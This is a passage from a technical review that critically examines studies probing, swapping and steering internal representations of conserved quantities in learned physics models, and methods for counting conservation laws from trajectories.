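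The early agreement may come more from the flows than from Walrus, since at step 15 both flows are still close to their simple initial striped pattern. Some later changes could also be legitimate, since a feature for straight boundaries between layers should fade once the boundaries curl up into vortices. Simulation 3 is harder to explain this way. It has the same viscosity as simulation 50, and the tracer does not affect the fluid's motion, so the difference must come from the starting conditions or from how Walrus encodes the tracer.

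Rosenfeld and Sonnewald are cautious about these findings. They studied one layer with one autoencoder, and warn that searching more than 20,000 features by eye invites confirmation bias. They also found that Walrus's one-step predictions contain too much fine structure, at scales that contribute heavily to the enstrophy. They link some of these errors to particular features in the abstract, but leave the relationship open in the body of the paper.

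### Energy in a pendulum network

The appendix to Liao and Cao's paper describes a much smaller search, on a pendulum network with one hidden layer of 16 units. The autoencoder had 64 features, 58 of them active, and reconstructed the hidden states almost perfectly. The best feature had a correlation of 0.84 with the energy, so it accounts for 71% of the variance, compared with 98% for their linear probe on a network of this size. Other features presumably account for the rest.

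They then set this feature to zero, which moved the network's output by 0.015, about seven times the 0.0022 for a random feature. A random feature may be less active than the best one, so a fairer control would be a feature with similar average activation.

More importantly, Liao and Cao had trained this network to output the energy, so it must contain a feature related to energy that affects the output. They do not report training an autoencoder on the pendulum network that predicts the next state, so their result does not show whether prediction alone produces an energy feature.

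### Energy in a language model

Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Emergent Physics Representations Learned In-Context by Large Language Models*, looked for representations of energy in Qwen3, a general-purpose language model. They simulated two systems, each with three masses joined by two springs. The masses move along a line in one system and hang as pendulums in three dimensions in the other. They wrote each position and velocity as a series of numbers, digit by digit. Given 64 to 1,024 past steps of one series, the model predicted the next 32, and its forecasts improved as the history grew longer.

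Qwen3 thus received only a partial history, the case in which representing energy explicitly might be worthwhile. Song and colleagues fitted 85 autoencoders, one for each combination of 17 blocks and five history lengths, with 10,240 features each. They correlated every feature with the total, kinetic and potential energy of the whole system. Their charts show that the strongest correlations were well above a random baseline. These correlations were weak in the first blocks, rose sharply towards the middle of the model and then levelled off. For the masses on a line, they also grew with the length of the history. For the pendulums, the correlation with kinetic energy fell at first and recovered only at the longest histories. The researchers attribute this to potential energy making up most of the total.

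It is doubtful that these features represent total energy, because the researchers rescaled each series by its own range before writing it out as text. For the masses on a line, doubling every velocity and every displacement from rest quadruples the energy but leaves the rescaled series exactly the same, as long as the masses don't pass each other. The model would receive identical text for both systems, so a feature can correlate with energy only through something that happens to vary with it, such as the oscillation frequency, which depends on the stiffness of the springs.

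Total energy also has only one value per trajectory, and the forecasting tests used ten trajectories per system. If the correlations were also computed from about ten trajectories, then the 174,080 features across the 17 blocks were compared with only about ten energy values. Even if the features were independent random numbers, the best of them would reach a correlation of about 0.97 by chance.

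The random baseline doesn't rule this out. Song and colleagues do not define the baseline, but its correlations for the masses on a line shrank steadily as the history grew, as they would if it drew a new random number at every time step. Such noise averages out over a long series, whereas a trajectory's energy stays constant. A fairer comparison would assign one random number to each trajectory, which would amount to the control task described earlier.

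They offer a second argument that the features encode energy itself, beyond its numerical value. Among the 1% of features that correlate most with total energy, the ones with higher correlations to it also tend to correlate more with kinetic and potential energy. But total energy is the sum of kinetic and potential energy, so a feature's covariance with the total is always the sum of its covariances with those two. Pure noise features would show the same pattern, to a degree that depends on how strongly the energies correlate with each other.

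Finally, Song and colleagues tested whether the features affect the forecast. In the four blocks with the highest correlations, they set the top 1% of features to zero and let the model finish its forecast. Errors rose at all three history lengths tested for the masses on a line, and mostly at the longer ones for the pendulums. They report no run that removed an equal number of other features, so the increase could come from disturbing the model at all, rather than from losing those particular features. Some of it could also come from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. MacMillan and Ouellette added that error back when they edited GraphCast, so that only the chosen feature changed, but Song and colleagues do not mention doing so. Removing 1% of features at random, through the same autoencoders, would measure both effects together.

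## Experiments that change the encoded quantity

The weights of a successful energy probe define a direction in the hidden state. Researchers can test whether the network uses the energy by changing the hidden state along that direction and observing the effect on the prediction. Setting features to zero, as Song and colleagues did, is a crude version of this test because it may produce a hidden state that never occurred in training. A donor swap is less disruptive because the new value comes from another real input.

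### How a donor swap works

Liao and Cao perform the swap on a frozen network in six steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for the quantity φ at one layer, and divide its weights by their length to get a direction û of length 1.
2. Draw a target state s and a donor state s′ at random, and compute their hidden states h(s) and h(s′).
3. Replace the target's component along û with the donor's: h_new = h(s) + û·[û·h(s′) − û·h(s)]. Everything at right angles to û stays the same.
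4. Run the remaining layers on h_new to get a new prediction.
5. Record Δg, the change in some number g taken from the prediction, and Δφ = φ(s′) − φ(s).
6. Repeat for many pairs and compute τ, the correlation between Δg and Δφ.

After step 3, the probe's reading for the target exactly equals its reading for the donor. If the rest of the network relies on that reading, the output should follow it and τ should be close to 1; otherwise τ should be close to 0. They also report the slope of the regression of Δg on Δφ. They predict only one step ahead to separate the effect of the swap from errors that build up over a rollout.

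They use two controls: swapping along the direction found by a probe refit to shuffled labels, and swapping along a random direction. Both should give a τ near 0. A large effect means little without the random-direction control. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) shifted the hidden states of an Atari world model along probe directions and found that larger shifts changed the predictions more (r ≥ 0.96). However, larger shifts along almost any direction would do that, and Zhang reports no random-direction control for these shifts.

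In the spring with four untrained units, a probe reads the energy with an R² of 0.94, but the prediction doesn't use that energy and stays the same when it is swapped. The probe gives equal weight to ReLU(q), ReLU(−q), ReLU(p) and ReLU(−p), so a swap adds the same number to all four. The next state depends only on q and p, which are the differences ReLU(q) − ReLU(−q) and ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), and adding the same number to both terms doesn't change either difference.

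### Swaps in pendulums, orbits and Poseidon

In the pendulum network, energy was readable with an R² of 1.00, but swapping it gave τ = −0.01 on next-state prediction. Liao and Cao then read out the turning point, the largest angle the pendulum reaches, from the same frozen hidden states. The pendulum is momentarily at rest there, so the energy H alone determines the angle (cos θ_max = −H/g). The same swap now gave τ = +0.97, with a slope 25 times that of a random direction.

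They got the same pattern for other systems:

| System | Quantity | τ, next-state prediction | τ, readout of the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, multilayer perceptron | energy | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Pendulum, GRU | energy | +0.02 | +0.79 |
| Pendulum, transformer | energy | +0.02 | +0.70 |
| LC circuit | energy | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Central force | angular momentum | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Wave | energy | 0.00 | +0.97 |
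| Kepler orbit | energy | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Kepler orbit | angular momentum | +0.04 | +0.35 |
| Poseidon, deepest encoder level | kinetic energy | +0.06 | +0.85 |

The Poseidon experiment used 512 pairs. With that many, τ varies by about 0.04 through chance alone, so +0.06 is compatible with no effect. The zero for the wave is also uninformative, because a probe could hardly read the energy from the next-state network in the first place.

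They conclude that the networks represent these quantities but do not use them to predict the next state, and that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity.

### Why a short step does not need the energy

The conclusion is plausible even without an experiment, because the formulas for a pendulum's next state contain no energy term. Liao and Cao call predicting the next state from the full state the worst case for finding a model that uses a conserved quantity.

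Their time step of 0.02 makes it more extreme. Energy would be more useful for a long jump. A swinging pendulum follows a closed loop in the plane of θ and ω, and how far it gets in a given time depends on its period, which depends only on the energy. The period at an amplitude of 90° is 18% longer than for very small swings. A network that had to jump several periods ahead could compute the energy, derive the period from it and advance the pendulum by the right fraction of a loop. Training the same network on jumps of different lengths would test whether it starts to use energy as the jumps get longer, but they used only the short step for the pendulum.

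The spring experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues come closer to testing a quantity the model needs. The spring's stiffness and the time step, which could be as long as a full period, varied between sequences, and the transformer had to infer both from the history because neither is part of the current state. They used a reverse probe to predict the hidden state from the matrix that carries position and velocity forward by one step, then replaced the real hidden state with the predicted one. In 18 of 25 transformers, the resulting predictions were better than always guessing the mean. For each of two rival numerical methods, the same procedure worked in only 11 of 25. They also built the matrix from a different time step to see whether the model would predict as if the data had that time step. The matrix method again did best in the two models for which they show results.

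Beating the mean is a weak test. A spring's stiffness is also a parameter rather than a function of the state, so it is not a conserved quantity in the sense used here. But it is constant along each trajectory, and the experiment shows that an intervention can detect the use of such a quantity when the network needs it. This doesn't always work. In their toy task with the hidden slope w, they tried to make each model behave as if w were 0.5. They succeeded in 4 of 25 models, partly succeeded in 5 and failed in 16. Some of those models did not encode w at all, but a failed intervention is still weaker evidence than a successful one.

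### A network that relied on energy could also score zero

The result of a swap depends on the number g. For next-state prediction, Liao and Cao describe g as the model's prediction "projected onto the invariant-sensitive output coordinate". This seems to mean one of the output variables, such as the predicted angular velocity. If so, τ would be about 0 even for a network that relied completely on energy.

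A network that models a spring might first compute the energy H and the phase, then predict the next position as √(2H)·cos α, where α is the phase one step later. Replacing H with a donor's energy H′ changes the predicted position by (√(2H′) − √(2H))·cos α, so more energy raises the position when cos α is positive and lowers it when cos α is negative. If the phases are evenly spread, the correlation between the change in position and H′ − H is 0. τ therefore fails to detect the effect of the swap, even though the prediction now has exactly the donor's energy.

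Overwriting the entire hidden state with the donor's makes the same point more generally. The network then predicts the donor's full next state, and because the pairs are independent, τ is the ordinary correlation between g and φ over the data. This correlation is 0 for the energy of a pendulum that swings equally to both sides, for the energy of the circuit and the wave, and for the energy and angular momentum of orbits that start in all directions. We would therefore expect the next-state zeros in the table whether or not the networks used these quantities.

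A better choice for g would be the energy of the predicted next state, computed from all the outputs. An energy-using network would then have a τ near 1, and the four-unit spring would have a τ of 0. Another option is to measure the average absolute change in the prediction and compare it with the change from a random direction. Liao and Cao write that the energy swap changes the pendulum's prediction no more than a random swap does, but the figures they give for this are signed slopes, in which increases and decreases cancel out as they do in τ.

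Their conclusion may well be right, since the argument from short time steps doesn't depend on the swaps. But on this reading of g, the swaps add very little support for that conclusion.

### A readout trained to output the quantity

The positive results come from a small additional network, called a head, that Liao and Cao trained to output the quantity from the frozen hidden states. The obvious objection is that swapping the energy must change the head's output, because the head was trained to output energy.

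For a linear head, this follows from the algebra, because the best linear head is the probe itself. A swap changes its output by the donor's probe reading minus the target's, so τ is the correlation between the probe's readings and the true values, which is the square root of R². An R² of 0.98 gives τ = 0.99, and Kepler's R² of 0.80 gives τ = 0.89. The four untrained spring units, in which the energy plays no part in the prediction, would give τ = 0.97, the same as the trained pendulum network.

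A nonlinear head could use other directions in the hidden state, so a positive result is likely but not certain. The results for the circuit and the Kepler orbit, 0.31 and 0.39, are far below what a linear head would give, so these heads probably did use other directions. Either way, the experiment measures a property of the head, because the next-state network was frozen and not used any further.

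Liao and Cao reply that the probe, the hidden states and the swap were identical in the two tests, so the verdict could not have changed if it were a fact about the representation. That is true, but it is consistent with the objection. The head is a new computation, and it depends on what it was trained to compute. Their two other replies are harder to dismiss. They say that a simple rule predicts which quantities will affect next-state prediction, and that the gap between the two values of τ predicts how well models generalise.

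### Momentum and the rule about outputs

According to the rule, swapping a quantity changes the next-state prediction if the quantity is roughly a linear function of the outputs, but not if the relation is purely nonlinear. Linear momentum is a sum of velocities, which are outputs, and swapping it had a strong effect. The energy of two bodies on a spring is quadratic in the outputs, and swapping it gave τ = −0.05. Liao and Cao regard the momentum effect as a confound because they attribute it to this algebraic relation between momentum and the outputs, not to the network using momentum.

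The rule also fits their results near the output of Poseidon, where swapping the total horizontal velocity gave τ = +0.36 and swapping the kinetic energy gave −0.04. They stress that the slope for the velocity was about 800 times the slope for the energy, but this ratio has little meaning because a slope depends on the units of the quantity. At the deepest encoder level, swapping the total velocity gave only +0.06, which the rule alone would not predict. They attribute this to the nonlinear decoder, all of which lies between that level and the output. A swap there would also leave a copy of the velocities unchanged if Poseidon's side connections carry them around the deepest level, as in an ordinary U-Net.

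The rule seems to describe the measurements correctly. It is also what we would expect from swapping an entire hidden state, because τ is then the correlation between the quantity and the output variable. We can therefore use the rule to predict when this test will give a nonzero result, but we learn little from it about what a network uses.

Liao and Cao report τ = −1.02 for momentum in the spring system, but they define τ as a correlation, which must lie between −1 and 1. Elsewhere the paper gives −0.69, and its summary table gives −0.71 for the spring and the wave together. The −1.02 is probably the regression slope, which has no such limits, mistakenly placed in a column of correlations.

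The negative sign is also odd. If g is the velocity of one of the two bodies, and the two velocities vary independently, swapping the entire hidden state would give τ = 1/√2, or about +0.71. The measured value has almost the same magnitude but is negative, so a donor with more momentum lowered the predicted velocity. Liao and Cao mention that the sign can be negative but do not explain why. Perhaps changing the hidden state only along the probe's direction produces a state that the later layers process incorrectly.

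In the experiment the paper calls its cleanest control, the momentum P stayed the same and the output changed to asinh(P), a function that grows more slowly as P gets larger. τ went from −1.02 to +0.60, which the paper attributes to the output's new algebra. But asinh(P) is nearly linear over a moderate range. If P is spread evenly between −3 and 3, its correlation with asinh(P) is 0.99, so by the paper's own rule the new output should be about as confounded as the old one. A simpler explanation is that the experiment replaced next-state prediction with a head trained to output a function of momentum, which makes this another readout trained on the answer. If −1.02 is a slope, the two numbers are also not on the same scale.

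Liao and Cao also describe the Kepler orbit as chaotic, but, as noted earlier, it is not. The label may come from the low probe score for the orbit's energy, or from the three-body problem, which is chaotic. None of their systems is clearly chaotic, so their results don't show whether the pattern would hold for a chaotic system such as a double pendulum.

### Copies in other directions

A network may store the same quantity in several directions at once, in which case a swap along one of them leaves the other copies in place. Liao and Cao accept this and argue that their positive values of τ are therefore lower bounds. The clearest evidence comes from their width sweep on pendulum networks with a head for energy:

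| Hidden units | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the probe | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| τ | +0.36 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.37 | +0.19 |

Above 16 units, the probe decodes the energy equally well, but the swap has less and less effect. The size of the effect also depends on the estimator. The paper's statistical tests used a more conservative one, whose details it does not give. With that estimator, the effect fell from +0.97 to +0.17 for the pendulum (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.28) and from +1.00 to +0.73 for angular momentum under a central force.

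Redundancy is as much of a problem for the zeros. They estimate that the rest of the network undoes between 76% and 99.9% of a swap's effect within one step. If so, a network could use energy to predict the next state and still hardly react to a swap along one direction. To rule this out for the pendulum, they swapped 5 and then 16 directions at once, and the slopes stayed close to those for random directions. This helps somewhat, but they also note that random swaps have larger effects when they involve several directions, which makes "close to random" a weaker finding. Signed slopes also have the same limitation as before.

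The hidden state may have no single energy direction to swap. If a network stores only a spring's position and momentum, changing the energy from H to H′ without changing the phase requires multiplying both variables by √(H′/H), which moves the hidden state in a different direction for every phase.

Hu and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to shift the timing of the predicted vortices behind a cylinder by eight frames, about a third of a cycle. Rotating pairs of features, with an angle that could vary over time, removed 26% of the squared error between the original forecast and the shifted one. Adding the best constant to individual features removed none of it, scaling features more than doubled it, and fixing them at constant values made it about six times as large. The team chose the settings on the same trajectory used to report the results, so 26% is probably too optimistic,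 but the differences between the methods are large. Rotation changes the phase of an oscillation and keeps its amplitude, whereas swapping energy would require changing the amplitude and keeping the phase.

### Twelve models and a shortcut

In their last reply, on generalisation, Liao and Cao compared twelve models of a task with a spurious shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer in training but not elsewhere. A probe recovered the relevant quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00. The six models that had relied on the shortcut had an average accuracy of 0.14 on out-of-distribution tests, while the other six scored 1.00. The gap, τ for a readout of the quantity minus τ for the model's own prediction, averaged −0.13 for the first six and +0.66 for the others. Its correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy across the twelve models was 0.97.

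This would be the most useful result in the paper if it held up, because it would let researchers predict failures from a frozen network. But Liao and Cao barely describe the task. They don't explain what the inputs or the shortcut were, or why six of the models came to rely on the shortcut and six did not. If the two groups differ because Liao and Cao trained them differently, many other measurements would separate them too.

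The correlation is also weaker evidence than twelve data points suggest, because the models form two clusters and any measure that clearly differs between them will have a correlation close to 1 with accuracy. The result is closer to one successful comparison between two kinds of model. A stronger test would use models that rely on the shortcut to varying degrees and check whether the gap also ranks them correctly.

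The meaning of the gap also changes between experiments. The pendulum network has a gap of 0.98, and a large gap there is interpreted as a sign that the network represents a quantity but does not use it. In the shortcut task, the models with the large gap are the ones that use the quantity. The two interpretations can't both hold for the same measurement, so it is unclear what a researcher should conclude from a large gap in a new model.

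### Steering Walrus

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, took a different approach with Walrus. They did not swap a known quantity between inputs. They looked for directions that correspond to visible features of a flow and pushed the model along them. The method has four steps:

1. Choose two groups of simulations that differ in one respect, for example flows with vortices and smooth (laminar) flows.
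2. Run Walrus on both and record the activations of the last of its 40 blocks, just before the decoder that turns activations back into physical fields.
3. Standardise the activations, average them within each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference Δ is the "vortex direction".
4. While Walrus makes a new forecast, replace the activations a of that block with a + α‖a‖²Δ/‖Δ‖², then rescale the result to the original length.

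The factor α sets the strength of the push, which is α‖a‖/‖Δ‖ times as long as the activations. An α of 0.1 therefore need not mean a 10% change, and the same α can produce pushes of different relative size in two different directions.

Subtracting the vortex direction from a shear flow with two large vortices made the vortices fade, and at α = 1 the flow was smooth. That alone would be weak evidence because Walrus predicts the change from one step to the next, so an edit that shrank the predicted changes would also leave the flow in its smooth starting state. Fear and colleagues therefore also added the direction to a laminar flow. Small values of α produced slight disturbances, and values between 0.4 and 0.5 produced well-formed vortices.

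A diffusion direction came from comparing simulations in which the tracer spreads quickly with ones in which it spreads slowly. Adding this direction blurred the boundaries between layers of fluid, and subtracting it sharpened them. A speed direction came from comparing the same simulations sampled at different frame rates. Adding it made a vortex form earlier in the forecast, and subtracting it made the vortex form later.

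### Directions that carry over to other kinds of physics

Fear and colleagues also applied directions from the shear flow to three other systems. In these tests they mostly averaged Δ over all positions and times, leaving one number per activation channel.

| System | Direction | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid heated from below (Rayleigh–Bénard convection) | vortex | convection patterns appear earlier and grow larger |
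| Gas without viscosity, with shock waves | vortex | more and larger rotating structures, mostly along the shocks |
| Gas without viscosity, with shock waves | speed | shock fronts move faster |
| Two reacting, diffusing chemicals (Gray–Scott system) | vortex | drifting spots turn into spirals |

Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect in both fluid systems. The chemical result is the most surprising, because that system has no moving fluid and so no vortices. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may represent rotation or spiralling abstractly, in a way that is not specific to any kind of physics.

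This is possible, but they judged the results by eye from individual frames, and they report no runs with a random vector of the same length. The Gray–Scott system produces spots, spirals or mazes depending on its parameters, so pushes in many different directions might move a forecast from one pattern to another. The speed result seems more reliable, since faster shock fronts are a specific effect that a random push would be unlikely to cause.

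What the directions encode is also uncertain. For the vortex direction, all 28 combinations of four Reynolds numbers and seven Schmidt numbers were sorted into a vortex group and a laminar group. Every Reynolds number occurs in both groups, and the Schmidt number affects only the tracer, so the groups must differ in something else, probably the starting conditions.

The full version of Δ contains a separate value for every position and time, so it is more like a template of an average vortex than a single concept. Consistent with this, subtracting the full Δ from a laminar flow reversed the pressure and vertical-velocity patterns, exchanging high and low, instead of flattening them. In the heated fluid, both adding and subtracting it increased convection. The averaged version did not have this problem, but it was weaker, producing a smaller vortex at α = 0.7 than the full version did at α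 = 0.2.

The diffusion direction has a similar problem. Adding it smoothed the velocity field as well as the tracer, but a real increase in the tracer's diffusion would leave the velocity unchanged, so the direction may represent smoothness in general. Fear and colleagues are cautious about whether the steered flows are physically realistic. They report that flows farther from forming vortices on their own need a stronger push to form them, and that strong pushes make the pressure and velocity unphysical.

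### Steering a vortex and using a conserved quantity

These results are better evidence of a causal effect than the next-state swaps, because the forecasts change in a recognisable way. They still do not show that Walrus uses a conserved quantity.

One reason is that the push takes place in the last block, which feeds the decoder directly. Any difference between vortex and laminar flows in the output must therefore appear as some difference in that block's activations, and adding the activation difference moves the output towards a vortex almost automatically. The total horizontal velocity near Poseidon's output responded to swaps for much the same reason.

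The other reason is that kinetic energy is a different kind of property from a vortex. A vortex is a pattern in the predicted velocities, so a model that predicts velocities has to represent it somehow. Kinetic energy is a single total determined by the velocities, and a model can predict every velocity correctly without computing it. Showing that Walrus uses this total would require changing it inside the network and finding that the predicted flow takes on the new energy.

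Even well-controlled steering leaves open whether a feature represents a particular physical variable. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) used GraphCast features found by MacMillan and Ouellette to edit forecasts of seven fast-growing tropical cyclones. Resetting a feature associated with convection to its normal level on days without storms reduced the predicted fall in the storm's central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa. The median reduction was 3.0 hPa for a feature associated with low-level vorticity, and less than 0.1 hPa for unrelated features that are active about equally often. The first two features clearly matter for storms, but Gu and Last caution that their physical labels come from correlations.

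Conversely, they found that a feature can be important to a prediction without corresponding to a known physical quantity. One such feature is active at the same points of GraphCast's mesh whatever the weather. Removing it increased the error in the two-day global forecast of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface by 19%.

The shear flow allows a more direct test of conservation, because its total kinetic energy can only fall. Researchers could add the vortex direction for a few steps, stop, and then track the energy of the forecast. If the energy rose afterward, Walrus would not be enforcing the law. If it kept falling, the result would be encouraging but inconclusive, because a model that has learned to produce realistic flows will tend to lose energy at a realistic rate even if it doesn't represent the total. MacMillan and Ouellette's check on conservation of mass in their edited hurricanes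 has the same limitation. Fear and colleagues do not report the energy of their steered flows.

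## Counting conservation laws from the shape of trajectories

Some methods estimate how many conserved quantities a system has from recorded motion, without labels or equations. Unlike probes and donor swaps, they don't need a named quantity to test. The recording can come from an experiment, a simulator or the rollouts of a learned dynamics model.

The idea behind these methods is geometric. The state of a system with N state variables is a point in an N-dimensional space. Fixing the value of one conserved quantity confines that point to a surface with one dimension fewer. Fixing a second removes another dimension, as long as the two are functionally independent, meaning that neither is a function of the other. (Fixing the square of the energy removes nothing if the energy is already fixed.) With n independent conserved quantities, the trajectory stays on a surface of N − n dimensions. If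 the trajectory is ergodic, it eventually passes close to every point of that surface. We can then measure the dimension of the set it fills and subtract:

number of conserved quantities = state dimension − trajectory dimension

### An oscillator, an orbit and a double pendulum

A mass on a spring has two state variables, position and momentum. In suitable units its trajectory is a circle, which has one dimension, so there is 2 − 1 = 1 conservation law. The conserved quantity is energy, which determines the circle's radius.

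A planet moving in a plane around a fixed star has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. It retraces the same ellipse, so its trajectory is a one-dimensional curve and there are 4 − 1 = 3 conservation laws. The energy fixes the length of the ellipse, the angular momentum then fixes its width, and the third conserved quantity is the direction of its long axis.

A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its state has four dimensions, two angles and two angular velocities. At high energy the motion is chaotic and a trajectory spreads through a three-dimensional region, so there is 4 − 3 = 1 conservation law, that of total energy. For small swings the pendulum behaves like two independent oscillators, each with its own constant energy. Its trajectory then winds around a two-dimensional surface shaped like a doughnut, so there are 4 − 2 = 2 conservation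 laws.

### Counting pairs of nearby points

Astronomers applied this argument to the orbits of stars long before machine learning researchers used it. *Using Correlation Integrals to Characterize 3D Stellar Orbits* counts pairs of points on an orbit that lie within a distance r of each other. The number of pairs grows in proportion to r on a curve, r² on a surface, and r^D on a D-dimensional set. The slope of a plot of the log of this number against log r is therefore the dimension.

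The slope is harder to measure than this suggests. Carpintero (2008), in *Finding how many isolating integrals of motion an orbit obeys*, simulated 5,487 orbits in a model galaxy where nearly every orbit has a dimension of 3. With 10,000 points per orbit, the estimates were widely scattered. He reran the 520 orbits with estimates below 2.5, using ten times as many points, and the new estimates still did not cluster around 3. Most did so only after he tuned the procedure, especially the time between samples. When that time was a tiny fraction of an orbital period, most close pairs of points were on the same stretch of the trajectory, so the slope at short distances was 1 even for an orbit of dimension 3. He needed a gap of about 0.3 periods.

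### How AI Poincaré works

Liu and Tegmark (2021), in *AI Poincaré*, estimate the dimension with a neural network. Their method takes one trajectory and has five steps:

1. Shift and rescale the data so that every direction has mean 0 and variance 1 (whitening). If the data have almost no variance in some direction, the matching weighted sum of state variables is constant. Count it as a linear conserved quantity and drop that direction.
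2. Add random Gaussian noise of scale L to the points of the trajectory (the walk step).
3. Train a network to map each noisy point back to the original (the pull step). It cannot undo noise along the surface, because it cannot know where on the surface the point started. It can undo noise that moved the point off the surface.
4. Choose one point on the trajectory, and apply the walk and the trained pull thousands of times from there. The results form a small cloud.
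5. Find the cloud's principal components and the share of the variance along each. Every component with a share below 0.1/N counts as a conserved quantity, because the pull step has flattened the cloud in that direction.

The mass on a spring illustrates the last step. After whitening, its trajectory is a circle of radius √2. The pull keeps noise along the circle, with a variance of about L², and removes noise across it. The only variance left across the circle comes from the curve bending away from its tangent. A point displaced by s along the tangent ends up about s²/(2√2) further inwards, and this shift has a variance of L⁴/4. The share of variance across the circle is therefore about L²/4. At L = 0.1 this is 0.25%, far below the 5% threshold, so the method counts one law. Above L ≈ 0.45, the share exceeds the threshold and the method no longer counts the law.

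### Five test systems

Liu and Tegmark tested the method on simulations of five systems, including a magnetic mirror, in which a magnetic field traps a charged particle.

| System | State variables | Trajectory dimension | Laws | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Planet in a plane | 4 | 1 | 3 | 100,000 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Magnetic mirror | 4 | 3 | 1 | 100,000 |
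| Three bodies in a plane | 12 | 6 | 6 | 200,000 |

AI Poincaré got all five counts of conserved quantities right. Repeating the local step from 100 random points on each trajectory gave the correct rounded count every time. A symbolic regression program run on the data found formulas for 10 of 13 conserved quantities. It failed on the direction of the planet's elliptical orbit, the energy of the double pendulum at large angles and the energy of the three-body system.

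Four of the six conservation laws for the three bodies are linear, so the whitening step finds them. These are the conservation of the two components of momentum and the two coordinates of the centre of mass. The centre of mass stays in place only because the total momentum was zero in this simulation. If the three bodies drifted together under the same law of gravity, the trajectory would have seven dimensions and the method would count five conservation laws, because it counts the quantities that are constant on the trajectory it receives.

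### The dependence on noise scale

The count is right only for a range of noise scales around L = 0.1. At large L the noise carries points across the surface, so the cloud spreads in all directions. Linear laws are still counted at large L, because a flat surface looks flat at any scale. When Liu and Tegmark did not remove linear quantities in the three-body problem, the count was about 6 at L between 0.1 and 0.2 and fell to about 4 at L of 1 or more.

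The failure at small L shows in the network's training loss. If L is the noise's standard deviation and the published losses are averages per coordinate, as their size suggests, a network that pulled points perfectly onto a surface of dimension s would have a loss of (s/N)·L². For the double pendulum at L = 0.1, this is ¾ × 0.01 = 0.0075, and the measured loss was 0.0076. For the three bodies, which have eight coordinates left after whitening, it is also 0.0075, and the measured loss was 0.0068. At L = 0.01, a network that simply returned its input would have a loss of 0.0001. The three-body network's loss was 0.000099, so it had learned almost nothing about the surface at that scale, and its cloud stayed round.

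Measurement noise raises the lower limit of the usable range of scales, because at scales smaller than the noise the trajectory has the full N dimensions. In a test on an ellipse, this limit rose with the noise. In the three-body data, the four linear laws were easy to find only when the added noise was below about 0.01.

Liu and Tegmark report that AI Poincaré beat three other ways of measuring dimension. Principal component analysis of the whole trajectory found only the linear laws, and an autoencoder needed a hand-tuned error threshold. Counting pairs of points gave the right answer for four of the five systems. Liu and Tegmark used only 1,000 points for this method because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points. Carpintero found that even 10,000 points were too few for an orbit of dimension 3, so the comparison is unfair to pair counting.

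Their check for overfitting is also weak. They trained the pull network on a trajectory's odd-numbered points and tested it on the even-numbered ones, which lie a thousandth or a hundredth of a time unit away. As with probes, holding out a separate stretch of the motion would be a better test.

### Comparing whole trajectories

Lu, Dangovski and Soljačić (2022), in *Discovering Conservation Laws using Optimal Transport and Manifold Learning*, start from many trajectories instead of one. Trajectories with different energies fill different surfaces, so the ways in which those surfaces vary should match the conserved quantities. Their method has four steps:

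1. Treat each trajectory as an unordered set of points, ignoring time.
2. Measure the distance between every two trajectories. Pair the points of one with the points of the other so that the average squared distance between partners is as small as possible, and take the square root. This is the 2-Wasserstein distance from the theory of optimal transport.
3. Turn the distances into similarities, and compute the functions that vary most slowly between similar trajectories. This technique, a diffusion map, gives each trajectory a list of coordinates.
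4. Score each coordinate and keep those above 0.6. The score is high if the coordinate varies over a long distance and if the earlier coordinates do not already predict it.

Lu and colleagues solved the case of a mass on a spring exactly. Its trajectories are circles. The optimal pairing of points on two circles with radii r₁ and r₂ moves each point straight outwards or inwards, so the distance between the trajectories is |r₁ − r₂|. The trajectories therefore form a line ordered by radius, and the first coordinate is cos(π√(E/E₀)), where E is the energy and E₀ the largest energy in the data. This coordinate decreases steadily as E rises, so it identifies the energy. In a simulation of 200 trajectories, the computed coordinate matched the formula with an R² of 0.9995.

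AI Poincaré counts the state-space dimensions that a single trajectory does not explore, whereas Lu and colleagues' method counts the independent ways in which trajectories differ. If every planet in a dataset had the same energy, their method would find two laws instead of three. If the pendulums in a dataset had different lengths, it would probably add a coordinate for length, which is a parameter, not a function of the state.

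Their approach also needs less complete data. When only the position of a mass on a spring is recorded, subtracting dimensions gives 1 − 1 = 0 laws. Lu and colleagues still recovered the energy (R² = 0.9961), because a mass with more energy swings further. Their approach is also less sensitive to noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to a pendulum's angle and angular velocity, the rank correlation between the coordinate and the energy was still 0.998. The noise blurs every trajectory by a similar amount, so the differences between them remain.

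### Chaotic and spatially extended systems

The table gives the main results on systems more complex than the spring. Where the method kept several coordinates, the correlations come from linear fits of those coordinates to the known quantities.

| System | Trajectories | Conserved quantities | Coordinates kept | Rank correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 200 | 1 | 1 | 0.9997 |
| Planet in a plane | 400 | 3 | 3 | 0.994, 0.992, 0.970 |
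| Double pendulum | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.996 |
| Oscillating chemical pattern | 400 | 1 | 2 | 0.999, 0.999 |
| Shallow-water waves | 400 | infinitely many | 3 | 0.995, 0.994, 0.985 |

For the double pendulum, the single coordinate tracks the total energy. When Lu and colleagues looked only at low-energy trajectories, they found two relevant coordinates, as the argument from small swings predicts. These matched the energies of the two independent oscillations with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.94, which rose to 0.93 and 0.99 at still lower energies. The score did not reveal this structure in the full dataset, and they found it because they knew to check low energies. Each trajectory also had to be long enough to spread over its surface, so it covered 50,000 time units, or about 6,000 swings of the slower oscillation.

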